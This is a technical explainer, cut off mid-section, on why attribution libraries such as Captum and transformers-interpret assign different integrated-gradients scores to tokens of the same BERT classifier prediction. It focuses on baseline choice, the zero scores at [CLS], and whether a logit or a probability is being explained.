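# Why attribution libraries disagree about the same BERT prediction, and when scores on the [CLS] token mislead

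## How a BERT classifier reaches a label and how its tokens are scored

BERT is a neural network for reading text. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues described how they trained it at Google on books and English Wikipedia, and they released the trained network for others to adapt. One common adaptation is a text classifier, a program that labels a text. It might label a film review as positive or negative, or a chat message with one of six emotions. The classifier returns a label and a probability, but no reason for either.

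Token attribution is a common way to give something like a reason for a model's prediction after it has been made. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and an attribution method gives each token in the text a number for its contribution to one output of the model. Software then colours the text by those numbers so that a person can see which words counted. Attribution can reveal behaviour that accuracy figures don't show. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their method, integrated gradients, to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" pushed the model towards "yes/no question".

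Two software libraries can run integrated gradients on the same BERT prediction and return different scores. One may assign most of the attribution to an ordinary word, while the other gives a large score to [CLS], a token that isn't in the original text. The disagreement is more surprising when one library calls the other to compute its scores, as transformers-interpret does with Captum. Finding the cause requires understanding in some detail how the model gets from the text to a label and how the tokens are then scored for that label.

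### From a sentence to a label

The first example in the transformers-interpret documentation is "I love you, I like you", which is short enough to follow through a BERT classifier. A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into entries from BERT's fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words have their own entries, while rarer words are split into several pieces. In an example on the *Transformers Interpret* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, "Macron" becomes "macro" and "##n", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Every word in "I love you, I like you" has its own entry, so the sentence is lowercased and split into seven tokens: "i", "love", "you", a comma, "i", "like" and "you".

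The tokenizer then adds special tokens. It puts [CLS], short for "classification", at the start of every text and [SEP], the separator, at the end. If the task involves a pair of texts, it also puts [SEP] between them. When a program feeds BERT several texts at once, the shorter ones are filled out with [PAD] tokens so that all have the same length. The example on its own needs no padding, so it now occupies nine positions.

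The embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector. The vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models that Devlin and colleagues mainly report on, and 1,024 in the larger. It is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position in the text and one for its segment (the first or second text of a pair). The two occurrences of "you" start with different vectors because their positions differ. [CLS] is always the same token in the same position and segment, so at this stage its vector is identical for every text and contains no information about love or liking.

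That changes in the layers above, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at all positions, using attention to set how much each position draws on the others. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so [CLS] can draw on the whole sentence even though it comes first. In a left-to-right model such as the original GPT, a token can't draw on later tokens, so a token in first place couldn't pick up anything about the sentence.

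After the last layer there are nine vectors again, one per position, and the classifier uses only the one at [CLS]. Devlin and colleagues write this vector as $C$. The classification head, the small network on top, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W$, with one row for each of the $K$ possible labels:

$$z = C W^{\top}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ are raw scores with no fixed range. The right-hand formula is the softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. If the logits for "positive" and "negative" were 2.0 and −1.0, the probabilities would be about 0.95 and 0.05, and the classifier would output "positive".

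Devlin and colleagues note that $C$, the final [CLS] vector, is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned, that is, trained further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network along with $W$, and the network learns to collect in $C$ whatever information helps predict the task's labels. A BERT model tuned for sentiment will therefore collect different information there from one tuned for topic.

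Most people run BERT from Hugging Face's transformers package, which adds a small layer between $C$ and the final matrix. The package also offers DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, and RoBERTa, a variant with a revised training procedure. Both also classify from the first position, although RoBERTa's tokenizer uses a different name for the start-of-text marker there. The discussion of the first position below applies to all three models.

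### Integrated gradients

The obvious way to ask which inputs mattered is to look at gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number moves slightly. Gradients are cheap to compute, since networks learn by means of them, but they have a well-known defect, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a function of one variable:

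$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method assigns $x$ a score of zero, even though only the change in $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output. Similarly, when a classifier assigns a label a probability near 1, its output can be so flat that small changes to any word barely affect it.

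Integrated gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients all the way from a reference input, the baseline, to the real one. For each input number $i$ it computes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the single model output being explained, such as the logit for "positive". The input is $x$, and $x_i$ is one of the numbers in it. The baseline $x'$ is an input of the same shape that stands for missing information. It is hard to decide what should count as missing information in a text, and several answers are in use. The number $\alpha$ marks a point on the straight line from the baseline, at 0, to the real input, at 1. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient of the output with respect to $x_i$ at that point. The formula averages this gradient over the whole path, then multiplies the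 average by the difference between the input and baseline values, $x_i - x'_i$. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half and the difference is 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1, which is the function's entire rise.

That the example comes out even is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

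$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. If the "positive" logit is 2.0 for the sentence and 0.5 for the baseline, the attributions sum to 1.5. One can read them as dividing up the output itself only if the baseline output is close to zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that it is.

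A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a network of this size, so it takes the gradient at $m$ points along the path and averages those. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 percent, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output bends so much along the way. Completeness supplies a test of whether $m$ was large enough. The convergence delta is the amount by which the computed attributions miss their required total:

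$$\delta = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}^{\text{computed}}_i(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

Captum's project description gives an example of a toy network with three inputs. The network's output changes from 1 at an all-zero baseline to about −2.15 at the actual input. The three attributions are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067. They add up to −3.1486, which differs from the change in output by a delta of about two ten-millionths. Layer conductance, a related method that scores the network's hidden units, is off by 0.063, or 2 percent. Using more steps reduces a large delta.

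A small delta shows only that the scores sum to nearly the required total for one input, one baseline and one output. The individual scores may still be wrong, because their errors can cancel in the sum. Two runs with different baselines can both have deltas near zero and still give "love" quite different scores. Both scores can be accurate, because each is measured relative to its own baseline.

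Completeness also doesn't determine how to split the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the real input. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path and so determines the minimum. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, moves the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns half the rise to each. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

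They justify integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that an attribution method ought to have. For instance, an input on which the function does not depend should receive zero, and two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. They prove that among methods that collect gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of such methods, counts several other sets of axioms that lead to the same formula, but notes that all of these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. A more important limit for comparing libraries is that the axioms apply only once $F$, $x$ and $x'$ are given. They guarantee that two correct programs agree, up to rounding and approximation error, when all three are the same, but they don't determine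 which $F$ or $x'$ to use.

The formula is harder to apply to BERT than to images because tokens have no intermediate values. A pixel can be half as bright, but the tokenizer outputs whole-number positions in a vocabulary list, so no token lies halfway between "love" and "like". The path therefore has to run through the vectors. Captum calls this layer integrated gradients, and its *Algorithm Descriptions* page defines it as the same integral taken along the straight line between a layer's values at the baseline and its values at the input. It is one kind of layer attribution, which assigns scores to the numbers at a chosen layer of the network.

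The input $x$ is then a list of 6,912 numbers, 768 for each of the nine tokens. Integrated gradients returns one attribution per number, none of which means anything to a reader. Scoring the token "love" requires combining its 768 attributions into one number. Adding them up is the simplest way and preserves completeness, but the formula for integrated gradients doesn't require it, and other methods are also in use.

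### Captum and transformers-interpret

Captum is a library for explaining models written in PyTorch, the programming framework used for most of these classifiers. A team at Facebook AI built it, and *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a toolkit for any PyTorch model and any kind of data, including images, text, audio and video. It has more than a dozen methods, including integrated gradients. Some score a model's inputs, some score the units of a hidden layer, and others trace how the inputs affect a single hidden unit.

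Because Captum is a general library, it contains no standard recipe for BERT. Kokhlikyan and colleagues leave the baseline to the user and warn that it should be chosen carefully. The user also picks the output and the layer, and gets back one score for every number at that layer. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, compare Captum with other attribution libraries and mark it as lacking any control over whether scores apply to tokens, words or sentences. Captum's scores for a BERT prediction therefore depend on the script that produced them, and the scores from two such scripts can differ from each other as much as either set differs from those of transformers-interpret.

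Captum's developers presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019 and published their paper in September 2020. As of July 2026, its project description still included the notice "currently in beta and under active development".

transformers-interpret takes the opposite approach. Charles Pierse, a machine-learning engineer in Dublin, wrote it to work only with Hugging Face models and to need as little code as possible. The user creates an "explainer" from a model and its tokenizer, then calls it on a text. For "I love you, I like you" and a DistilBERT sentiment model, the PyPI page gives this result:

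| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.0 |
| i | 0.278 |
| love | 0.779 |
| you | 0.386 |
| , | −0.018 |
| i | 0.121 |
| like | 0.191 |
| you | 0.340 |
| [SEP] | 0.0 |

The ranking looks sensible, with "love" well ahead, but two details are suspicious. The special tokens score exactly zero, which seems to reflect how the package sets up the calculation more than how DistilBERT behaves. The squares of the scores also add up to 1, which raw attributions would do only by coincidence, so the package has evidently rescaled them. Their sum (about 2.08) therefore no longer has to match any difference in the model's output, and a reader cannot use the table to check completeness.

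According to its README file, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, the *transformers-interpret* package provides a short interface to Captum, which computes all of the attributions. The core methods are integrated gradients and its layer version.

According to piwheels' *transformers-interpret* page, Pierse published version 0.1.0 of the package on 12 February 2021 and version 0.10.0, the latest of 36, on 6 April 2023. Nineteen of the versions date from 2021, sixteen from 2022 and one from 2023. The notes on ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers-interpret* page show that the package gained features over that time. Version 0.6.0 added scores for every label at once, 0.7.2 added support for models that label individual words, and 0.8.1 added support for pairs of texts and a partial fix for RoBERTa. Support for image classifiers followed in October 2022.

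Development of the package then stopped. The README still describes it as in active development, but in February 2026 ecosyste.ms listed its last change as more than two years old, with 42 open issues. People still use it, with about 22,600 downloads from PyPI in a month. Maintained alternatives for the same Hugging Face classifiers include the Interpreto library of Poché and colleagues, which offers integrated gradients and by default explains logits and scores whole words.

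The transformers-interpret package requires Captum 0.3.1 or later, with no upper limit, so a new installation can pair its 2023 interface with a much more recent Captum. Two colleagues comparing results from the same version of transformers-interpret may therefore be using different versions of Captum.

A script that calls Captum directly and one that calls transformers-interpret run the same integrated gradients code if they use the same Captum version. If they also use the same classifier and text but still disagree, the cause must be in the settings, the other model inputs, or the processing of the attributions afterwards. The settings that can differ are the baseline, the class, whether its score is a logit or a probability, the embedding layer where the path runs, and the number and spacing of the steps. The other inputs that can differ are the position IDs, segment IDs and attention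 mask. After computing the attributions, the scripts can differ in how they reduce each token's 768 numbers to one, rescale the scores, merge word pieces into words, and display special tokens.

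## The baseline that stands for missing words

Integrated gradients scores each token by comparison with a baseline, so a text such as "I love you, I like you" needs a version with its information removed. For a photograph, a black image of the same size is a natural choice. The formula needs a baseline of the same shape as the input, so an empty text won't work for BERT. Scripts instead replace each token with a filler, which keeps the text the same length.

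Besides [PAD], BERT's vocabulary has two tokens that could serve as the baseline. [UNK] stands for a word that the tokenizer can't build from its pieces, and [MASK] replaced hidden words during BERT's training. A script can also use vectors of zeros instead of a token. In each case, it has to either replace [CLS] and [SEP] or leave them in place, and that choice can determine the score of [CLS] before the model runs.

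### What each library uses

When a script names no baseline, Captum uses zero. In the layer version of integrated gradients, it treats that zero as a token ID. Captum runs a list of zeros as long as the text through the model and records the vectors at the chosen layer. It does the same with the real token IDs, and the path joins the two sets of vectors. [PAD] has ID 0 in BERT's vocabulary, so the path for the example sentence starts from the vectors for nine [PAD] tokens. An answer on GitHub describes the default as "effectively PAD for BERT". The code does not distinguish special tokens from words, so [PAD] also replaces [CLS] and [SEP].

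Captum's default baseline of zero means something different when a script first converts the tokens to vectors and then runs ordinary integrated gradients on those vectors, as in an example on Captum's *Utilities* page that names no baseline. The baseline is then a vector of zeros, which in the released BERT is not the vector of [PAD] or any other token. Two Captum scripts that both omit the baseline can therefore use different ones.

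Captum's tutorial *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* builds its own baseline instead of using the library's default. It explains a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage, so the input consists of [CLS], the question, [SEP], the passage and a final [SEP]. The baseline keeps these three special tokens and replaces every other token with [PAD]. Someone who copies the tutorial therefore gets a different baseline from someone who relies on the default, even though both use Captum.

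Seldon's explanation library, Alibi, has a worked example called *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, which uses the same DistilBERT model and sentence as the transformers-interpret documentation. The example's code keeps the tokenizer's special tokens in place and replaces every other token with [PAD]. The user's script builds this baseline and passes it to Alibi.

transformers-interpret builds its baseline without asking the user. Its published scores imply that it keeps [CLS] and [SEP], for a reason that the arithmetic below makes plain. For the words it most likely uses [PAD]. A user quotes part of the package's source code in GitHub's *Text attribution fails for XLM-Roberta models*, and that part follows the Captum tutorial almost line for line.

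Inseq, a library for explaining models that generate text, also relies on Captum but overrides Captum's default baseline. When the user JanAthmer asked how to set a baseline of zero, Inseq's maintainers replied that it used the unknown-word token and had no option to change it. They suggested editing a line in a local copy. In Inseq's source code, end-of-text markers stay unchanged in the baseline unless the caller asks otherwise. If a tokenizer has no unknown-word token, Inseq uses the padding token instead. Because Inseq accepts only text generators, it cannot be one of the libraries that disagree about a BERT classifier.

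For "I love you, I like you", the baselines look like this:

| Set-up | First position | Seven text tokens | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | [CLS] | i, love, you, comma, i, like, you | [SEP] |
| Captum's layer method, no baseline given | [PAD] | [PAD] at each | [PAD] |
| Captum on ready-made vectors, no baseline given | zeros | zeros at each | zeros |
| Recipe from Captum's BERT tutorial | [CLS] | [PAD] at each | [SEP] |
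| Alibi example | [CLS] | [PAD] at each | [SEP] |
| transformers-interpret | [CLS] | probably [PAD] at each | [SEP] |
| Inseq's rule (text generators only) | unknown-word token | unknown-word token at each | end marker |

A user can instead pass Captum an [UNK] baseline, and the answer on GitHub includes code for one. That code takes only the number of tokens in the input and fills every position with the same token, so a user who counts all nine positions will also replace [CLS] and [SEP] with [UNK].

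Captum's default baseline also varies more than the table shows, because token number 0 differs between models. In RoBERTa's vocabulary, number 0 is the start-of-text marker and padding is number 1, so the default baseline for a RoBERTa classifier is a row of start markers. The first position of the real text already holds a start marker, so the default leaves that position unchanged. A user who moves a script from BERT to RoBERTa without setting the baseline changes both the filler token and the treatment of the first position.

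Captum's documentation makes this mistake easy to make. According to its *Utilities* page, two of Captum's text helpers use token number 0 by default. The page gives PAD as the typical filler for one, but for the other it describes 0 as "commonly used for unknown token". Each description is right for some tokenizers. Looking up the tokenizer's padding or unknown-word token by name avoids the problem.

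### Why a token kept in the baseline scores zero

Let $e_t$ be the vector of the token at position $t$, and $e'_t$ the vector in the baseline at the same position. If the script adds up the 768 attributions of a token, its score is

$$s_t = \sum_{d=1}^{768} \left(e_{t,d} - e'_{t,d}\right)\,\bar{g}_{t,d}$$

where $\bar{g}_{t,d}$ is the gradient averaged along the path. Suppose that the baseline keeps [CLS]. If the script also leaves the position and segment of [CLS] alone, the vector there is the same in the text and the baseline. Every difference in the sum is then 0, and so is the score, however large the gradients are. Seldon gives this reason for the zeros in the Alibi example, where the path at a kept token runs from $x$ to $x$.

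Such a zero contains no information about the classifier, because [CLS] would score zero for every text and every label whether the network ignored the token or depended on it completely.

A toy model with two tokens and one number per token shows how the baseline affects the credit each token gets. [CLS] has the value $c = 1$, the only word has the value $w = 2$, and [PAD] has the value 0. The output is $F = c \times w$, which crudely imitates how [CLS] draws on a word through attention.

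If the baseline replaces both tokens with [PAD], $c$ and $w$ grow together along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. The gradient with respect to $c$ equals $w$, which averages 1, so [CLS] scores $1 \times 1 = 1$. The gradient with respect to $w$ equals $c$, which averages one half, so the word scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. If the baseline keeps [CLS], $c$ stays at 1 along the whole path, so [CLS] scores 0. The gradient with respect to $w$ is always 1, so the word scores $2 \times 1 = 2$.

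Both sets of scores add up to 2. The output is 0 at both baselines, and both convergence deltas are exactly zero. One script would attribute the output equally to [CLS] and the word, and the other would attribute all of it to the word, although both use the same model, text and formula. In a real BERT classifier, the two baselines will usually give different outputs, so the totals may differ too.

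If the baseline keeps [CLS], Captum by default gives that token a score of exactly zero. The option `multiply_by_inputs` is on, so Captum multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between input and baseline, which is zero for [CLS]. A user who turns the option off gets the averaged gradients alone, which the documentation calls local attribution. [CLS] can then have a large score, and the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

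The difference at [CLS] also depends on the layer. Above the embedding layer, the vector at [CLS] already draws on the other positions, so it will differ between the real text and a row of [PAD] tokens even if both include [CLS]. Seldon recommends the embedding layer partly because a hidden layer mixes in interactions between tokens.

### The zeros in transformers-interpret's published scores

The README of transformers-interpret gives most scores to sixteen decimal places or more, so the 0.0 beside [CLS] in "I love you, I like you" is an exact zero, not a small number rounded down. [CLS] and [SEP] also score 0.0 when the package explains a model that finds names in a text. In the release notes on ecosyste.ms, an example that scores how well a passage answers "How many people live in Berlin?" has 0.0 at [CLS] and both [SEP] tokens. A baseline that keeps these tokens unchanged explains the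 zeros across all these models and tasks, whereas it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the gradients to cancel each time.

Since version 0.1.11, the package's text classifier explainer has scored only the word vectors by default, leaving out position and segment vectors. Version 0.2.0 let users score the position vectors instead, and its notes show both results for one RoBERTa sentence. The start and end markers both score 0.0 on word vectors, but on position vectors the end marker scores 0.08 while the start marker still scores 0.0. The formula would give this pattern if the baseline set every position number to 0, as the Captum tutorial does when it scores position vectors, because the start marker is already at position 0 and the end marker is not.

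A similar explanation fits the package's question-answering example. In the README on PyPI, [CLS] scores 0.0 for the start of the answer, while the two [SEP] tokens score −0.096 and −0.089. According to the release notes, this explainer averages the attributions to word, position and segment vectors where it can. If the position and segment baselines are all zeros, [CLS] matches the baseline in token, position and segment. The [SEP] tokens match it only in token, so the position and segment parts of their average can differ from zero. The source code quoted on GitHub confirms that the package's baseline for segment numbers is all zeros.

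One zero score in the README's zero-shot example remains unexplained. In the example, a BART model decides whether a sentence about Apple's new Macbook concerns finance, technology or sports, without training on those labels. The first word of the sentence, "Today", scores exactly 0.0 for all three labels, even though it is an ordinary word that a sensible rule for keeping special tokens would not keep.

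At least two programming errors could produce this result. The baseline might contain "Today" at that position by mistake, which would force its score to zero. Or the list of scores might have shifted by one place against the list of tokens, so that the zero of a special token appears beside the first word. A shift would also help explain why "the", just before "new Macbook", has the largest score in absolute value for finance (−0.89) and sports (0.48), but this is thin evidence because "the" could have a large score for other reasons. Printing the token IDs of the text and the baseline side by side would show which explanation, if either, is right. Until someone does that, the zero should not count as evidence that BART ignored the word.

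A rule that keeps special tokens in the baseline can also hide words from the original text. Alibi's example treats everything on the tokenizer's list as special, including [UNK]. In a second example, Seldon explains a classifier of film reviews after replacing all but roughly the 10,000 most common words with [UNK]. One negative review then contains the phrase "his performance was quite [UNK]". The [UNK] scores zero by construction because the baseline has the same token in that position, though the model may well have reacted to it. A safer rule would keep only [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD].

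### The case for each filler

The choice of filler partly determines what a score measures. A score for "love" against [PAD] measures the effect of replacing padding with "love", while a score against [UNK] measures the effect of replacing an unrecognised word with it. If BERT summed one contribution per token, with the same weights at every position, changing the filler would shift the score of every replaced token by the same amount. Their ranking would stay the same, though small positive scores could become negative. Because BERT's layers combine tokens in more complicated ways, changing the filler can also change the ranking.

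[PAD] is the closest thing in BERT's vocabulary to a token that means "no word here". It is easy to find in any BERT tokenizer, and using it makes results comparable with those from the Captum tutorial and the Alibi example. However, an attention mask normally hides [PAD] from the model, so training does little to teach BERT how to interpret an unmasked [PAD]. The Captum tutorial's mask leaves every position visible, so its baseline gives BERT a text made almost entirely of unmasked [PAD] tokens.

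[UNK] at least represents a word, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring what the identity of "love" added, rather than the presence of any word in that position. But BERT's tokenizer can spell most unfamiliar words from smaller pieces, so [UNK] is rare in normal training data and its vector may be poorly trained. Fine-tuning can change this. In the training data for Seldon's film-review classifier, [UNK] replaced less common words, and the classifier may have learned to associate the token with either positive or negative reviews. An [UNK] baseline would then carry some sentiment. A Hugging Face demonstration of Captum's layer method offers both [UNK] and [PAD] and describes them as popular choices, but includes no measurements favouring either.

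[MASK] is arguably the baseline that BERT was most directly trained to treat as a missing word. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by selecting 15 percent of the tokens in a text, replacing most of those with [MASK] and having the network predict the originals. But this also taught BERT to infer a missing word from its neighbours. Given "I [MASK] you, I like you", the network may restore something close to "love", in which case the baseline removes less information than it appears to. Replacing every word with [MASK] leaves nothing to infer from, but the resulting sentence is far from the 15 percent that BERT saw in training. Fine-tuning also usually involves no [MASK] tokens, so the classification head has usually not been trained on inputs that contain them.

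The zero vector doesn't depend on the vocabulary or on how the model was trained. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest it for text models, observing that unimportant words tend to have short vectors after training, so a vector of length zero can be seen as the extreme case. They concede that it doesn't correspond to any valid text. In BERT, its effect depends on where the script inserts it. Replacing only the word vectors with zeros leaves the position vectors intact, while replacing the embedding layer's whole output also erases word order and makes every position, including [CLS], identical.

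None of these arguments shows which baseline to use for every classifier, but running the classifier on candidate baselines can rule some out. Suppose a row of [PAD] tokens gets a probability of 0.90 for "positive" and the real sentence gets 0.99. The attributions then divide up a rise of only 0.09, and they explain almost none of the 0.90 that the model assigns to an input with no words. With two labels, the baseline probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both be near zero, and a baseline that suits one label may suit the other badly.

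A user can also average the scores from several baselines. Captum has a helper that draws baselines at random from lists of permitted values for each input. The averaged scores still add up to the output on the text minus the average output on the baselines, because completeness holds for each run. Averaging reduces the influence of any one filler, but it can hide that a word's scores had opposite signs under two of them, so the separate runs are worth looking at first.

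### Replacing one word at a time

A baseline can also use ordinary words instead of fillers. An example on Captum's *Utilities* page starts with the text "He feels depressed right now" and replaces "He" with "It" and "depressed" with "neutral" to make the baseline. The tool in that example is meant mainly for methods that swap parts of a text in and out, but this kind of baseline also works with integrated gradients when it has the same number of tokens as the original text.

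If the baseline for "I love you, I like you" is "I know you, I like you", eight of the nine tokens are the same in both, so each of them scores exactly zero at the embedding layer. By completeness, the score for "love" is the entire difference between the two outputs. This score is easy to understand because it is just the effect of writing "love" instead of "know". Running the classifier on both sentences would give the same difference, and integrated gradients only adds a division of it among the 768 numbers in the embedding of "love".

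Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, turned this one-word comparison into a method for scoring whole texts. For each word $i$ the baseline $x^{(i)}$ is the original text with only that word replaced, and Enguehard proposed [MASK] as the replacement in place of [PAD]. The score of the word is

$$s_i = \sum_d \left(e_{i,d} - e^{\text{mask}}_{i,d}\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,(x - x^{(i)})\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

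Sequential integrated gradients aims to keep the texts along the path close to the one the model read. Ordinary integrated gradients fades in all the words at once, so halfway along the path every word is blended with its filler. The sequential method fades in each word on its own path and leaves the other words intact. With 50 steps per path, the seven text tokens need 350 gradient calculations, compared with 50 for the ordinary method.

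Each score satisfies its own version of completeness, $s_i = F(x) - F(x^{(i)})$, but the scores don't add up to any common total. In the toy model above, with the filler at 0, fading in the word while [CLS] stays in place gives the word a score of 2, and fading in [CLS] while the word stays in place gives [CLS] a score of 2 as well. The scores sum to 4, but the output is 2, so treating them as shares of the prediction overstates the contribution of both tokens.

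Redundant words cause the opposite problem. Suppose that a model needs only one affectionate word to reach its full output, so that

$$F(a, b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if "love" and "like" are present and 0 if a filler replaces them. With both words in the text, removing one leaves the output at 1. The sequential method gives each word a score of zero, even though without both the output would fall to 0. Ordinary integrated gradients fades them in together and gives each a score of one half. In a sentence that says much the same thing twice, this is a serious reason to keep the ordinary method, or at least to run both.

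*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) keeps the usual baseline but changes the path from it to the text. A point halfway between the vectors of [PAD] and "love" is not the vector of any word, and BERT never trained on inputs like it, so gradients there may not reflect much about how the model handles language. Sanyal and Ren therefore build the path from points close to real words. Starting at "love", their method picks a neighbouring word that leads towards the baseline, then adjusts its vector so that each number in the vector only rises or only falls along the path. It repeats this until it has enough points.

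This path is not straight, so the method is no longer guaranteed to treat interchangeable inputs alike. The path also depends on which words lie near "love" in the model's vocabulary. Its steps can be uneven, so using only a few may leave a larger convergence delta. In return, the method takes gradients at points that resemble the model's normal input, which matters more to someone who distrusts BERT's behaviour between word embeddings than to someone who cares about the axioms.

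Both papers tested their methods on sentiment classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those words, and measured how the prediction changed, assuming that better scores should identify the words the prediction depends on. Sanyal and Ren reported that their method did better than ordinary integrated gradients on most of these comparisons, and Enguehard reported the same for the sequential method.

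Those results are encouraging, but tests of this kind can't compare baselines neutrally. To remove a word, a test has to delete it or replace it, and either choice is itself an assumption about how to represent a missing word. A test that fills the gaps with [PAD] or [MASK] may favour scores measured against the same token. The sequential method has a further advantage on tests that remove few words, because it measures the effect of removing a single word. A fairer comparison would repeat each test with several fillers and check whether the same method wins every time.

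## Which output and which embedding layer the scores refer to

Two scripts that use the same baseline can still disagree because they explain different outputs. For "I love you, I like you", a sentiment classifier produces two logits and two probabilities, but the function $F$ in integrated gradients must return a single number. Captum's *FAQ* explains that the `target` setting selects one value from the model's output. The user's code determines whether that value is a logit or a probability.

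### A logit, a probability or a difference

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" and "positive" logits of −2 and 3 on the real text, and 0.5 and −0.2 on the baseline. By completeness, scores for the positive logit must add up to 3 − (−0.2) = 3.2. Softmax turns the same logits into a "positive" probability of 0.993 on the text and 0.332 on the baseline, so scores for the probability add up to about 0.66. A script can also explain the positive logit minus the negative one, in which case the scores add up to 5 − (−0.7) = 5.7.

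If the three sets of scores differed only in scale, the choice would hardly matter. But a softmax probability depends on every logit, as its gradient shows:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of $x_i$ on the logit of class $k$. The sum is its average effect on all the logits, weighted by their classes' current probabilities. A change in the input raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's logit is greater than this average. In an emotion classifier, a word can therefore raise the logit for "joy" but lower the probability of "joy", because it raises the logit of another likely class even more.

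With two classes, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial p_+}{\partial x_i} = p_+\,p_-\left(\frac{\partial z_+}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_-}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

so only the difference between the logits affects the probability. A toy classifier with two words and the logits above makes this concrete. Suppose that "love" adds 2.7 to the positive logit and takes 3 from the negative one, while "film" adds 0.5 to both.

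| Output explained | "love" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Negative logit | −3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Positive minus negative logit | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Probability of "negative" | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |

"Film" has a positive score for both logits, though it doesn't help the classifier choose between the labels. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that "film" was evidence of a good review.

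The scores in the two probability rows are equal in size and opposite in sign because the probabilities add up to 1 at every point on the path. Any change that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so picking the other class reverses the sign of every gradient and therefore of every score. The two logits don't have to add up to a fixed number, so their scores can have the same sign, as they do for "film" here, and their totals (3.2 and −2.5) can differ in size.

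Adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number differs from text to text. So two classifiers could return identical probabilities for every text and still get different attribution scores for their logits. This doesn't break the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions, because the two classifiers' logits are different functions.

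Probability scores have a different weakness, which is that they can depend heavily on how the model responds to inputs that are still mostly baseline. The factor $p_+p_-$ in the two-class formula is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely, but less than 0.007 at the real text in the example. If the logit difference rises steadily from −0.7 to 5 along the path, half of the rise in probability comes in the first 24 percent of the path. An odd choice of filler therefore does more harm, and a calculation with 20 evenly spaced steps has only about five in that stretch.

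Scores for the logit difference weight every part of the path equally. If each word's effect on the logits stays the same along the path, as in the toy classifier, the two-class probability scores are the logit-difference scores multiplied by a constant, so a library that rescales its scores would display the same numbers for both. In BERT, the effect of "love" can change along the path as the other words' embeddings change, so the two outputs can rank the words differently.

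For a two-class model, the logit difference is usually better for explaining why one label won. It leaves out whatever raises both logits, and it doesn't flatten as the classifier becomes confident. The probability is reasonable when a later step depends on it, for instance when a moderation system removes messages above 0.9. A single logit is harder to justify with two classes, though it is simple to compute and doesn't require choosing a rival class. With seven emotions, using the difference requires choosing a rival, and "why joy rather than surprise" and "why joy rather than anger" can have different answers.

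### What each library explains by default

Captum has no standard output for a text classifier. Hugging Face classifiers return logits, so the scores refer to the logit of the chosen class if a script passes the logits on unchanged, or to its probability if the script applies softmax first. The line that determines this is often in a short wrapper function, far from the call to integrated gradients.

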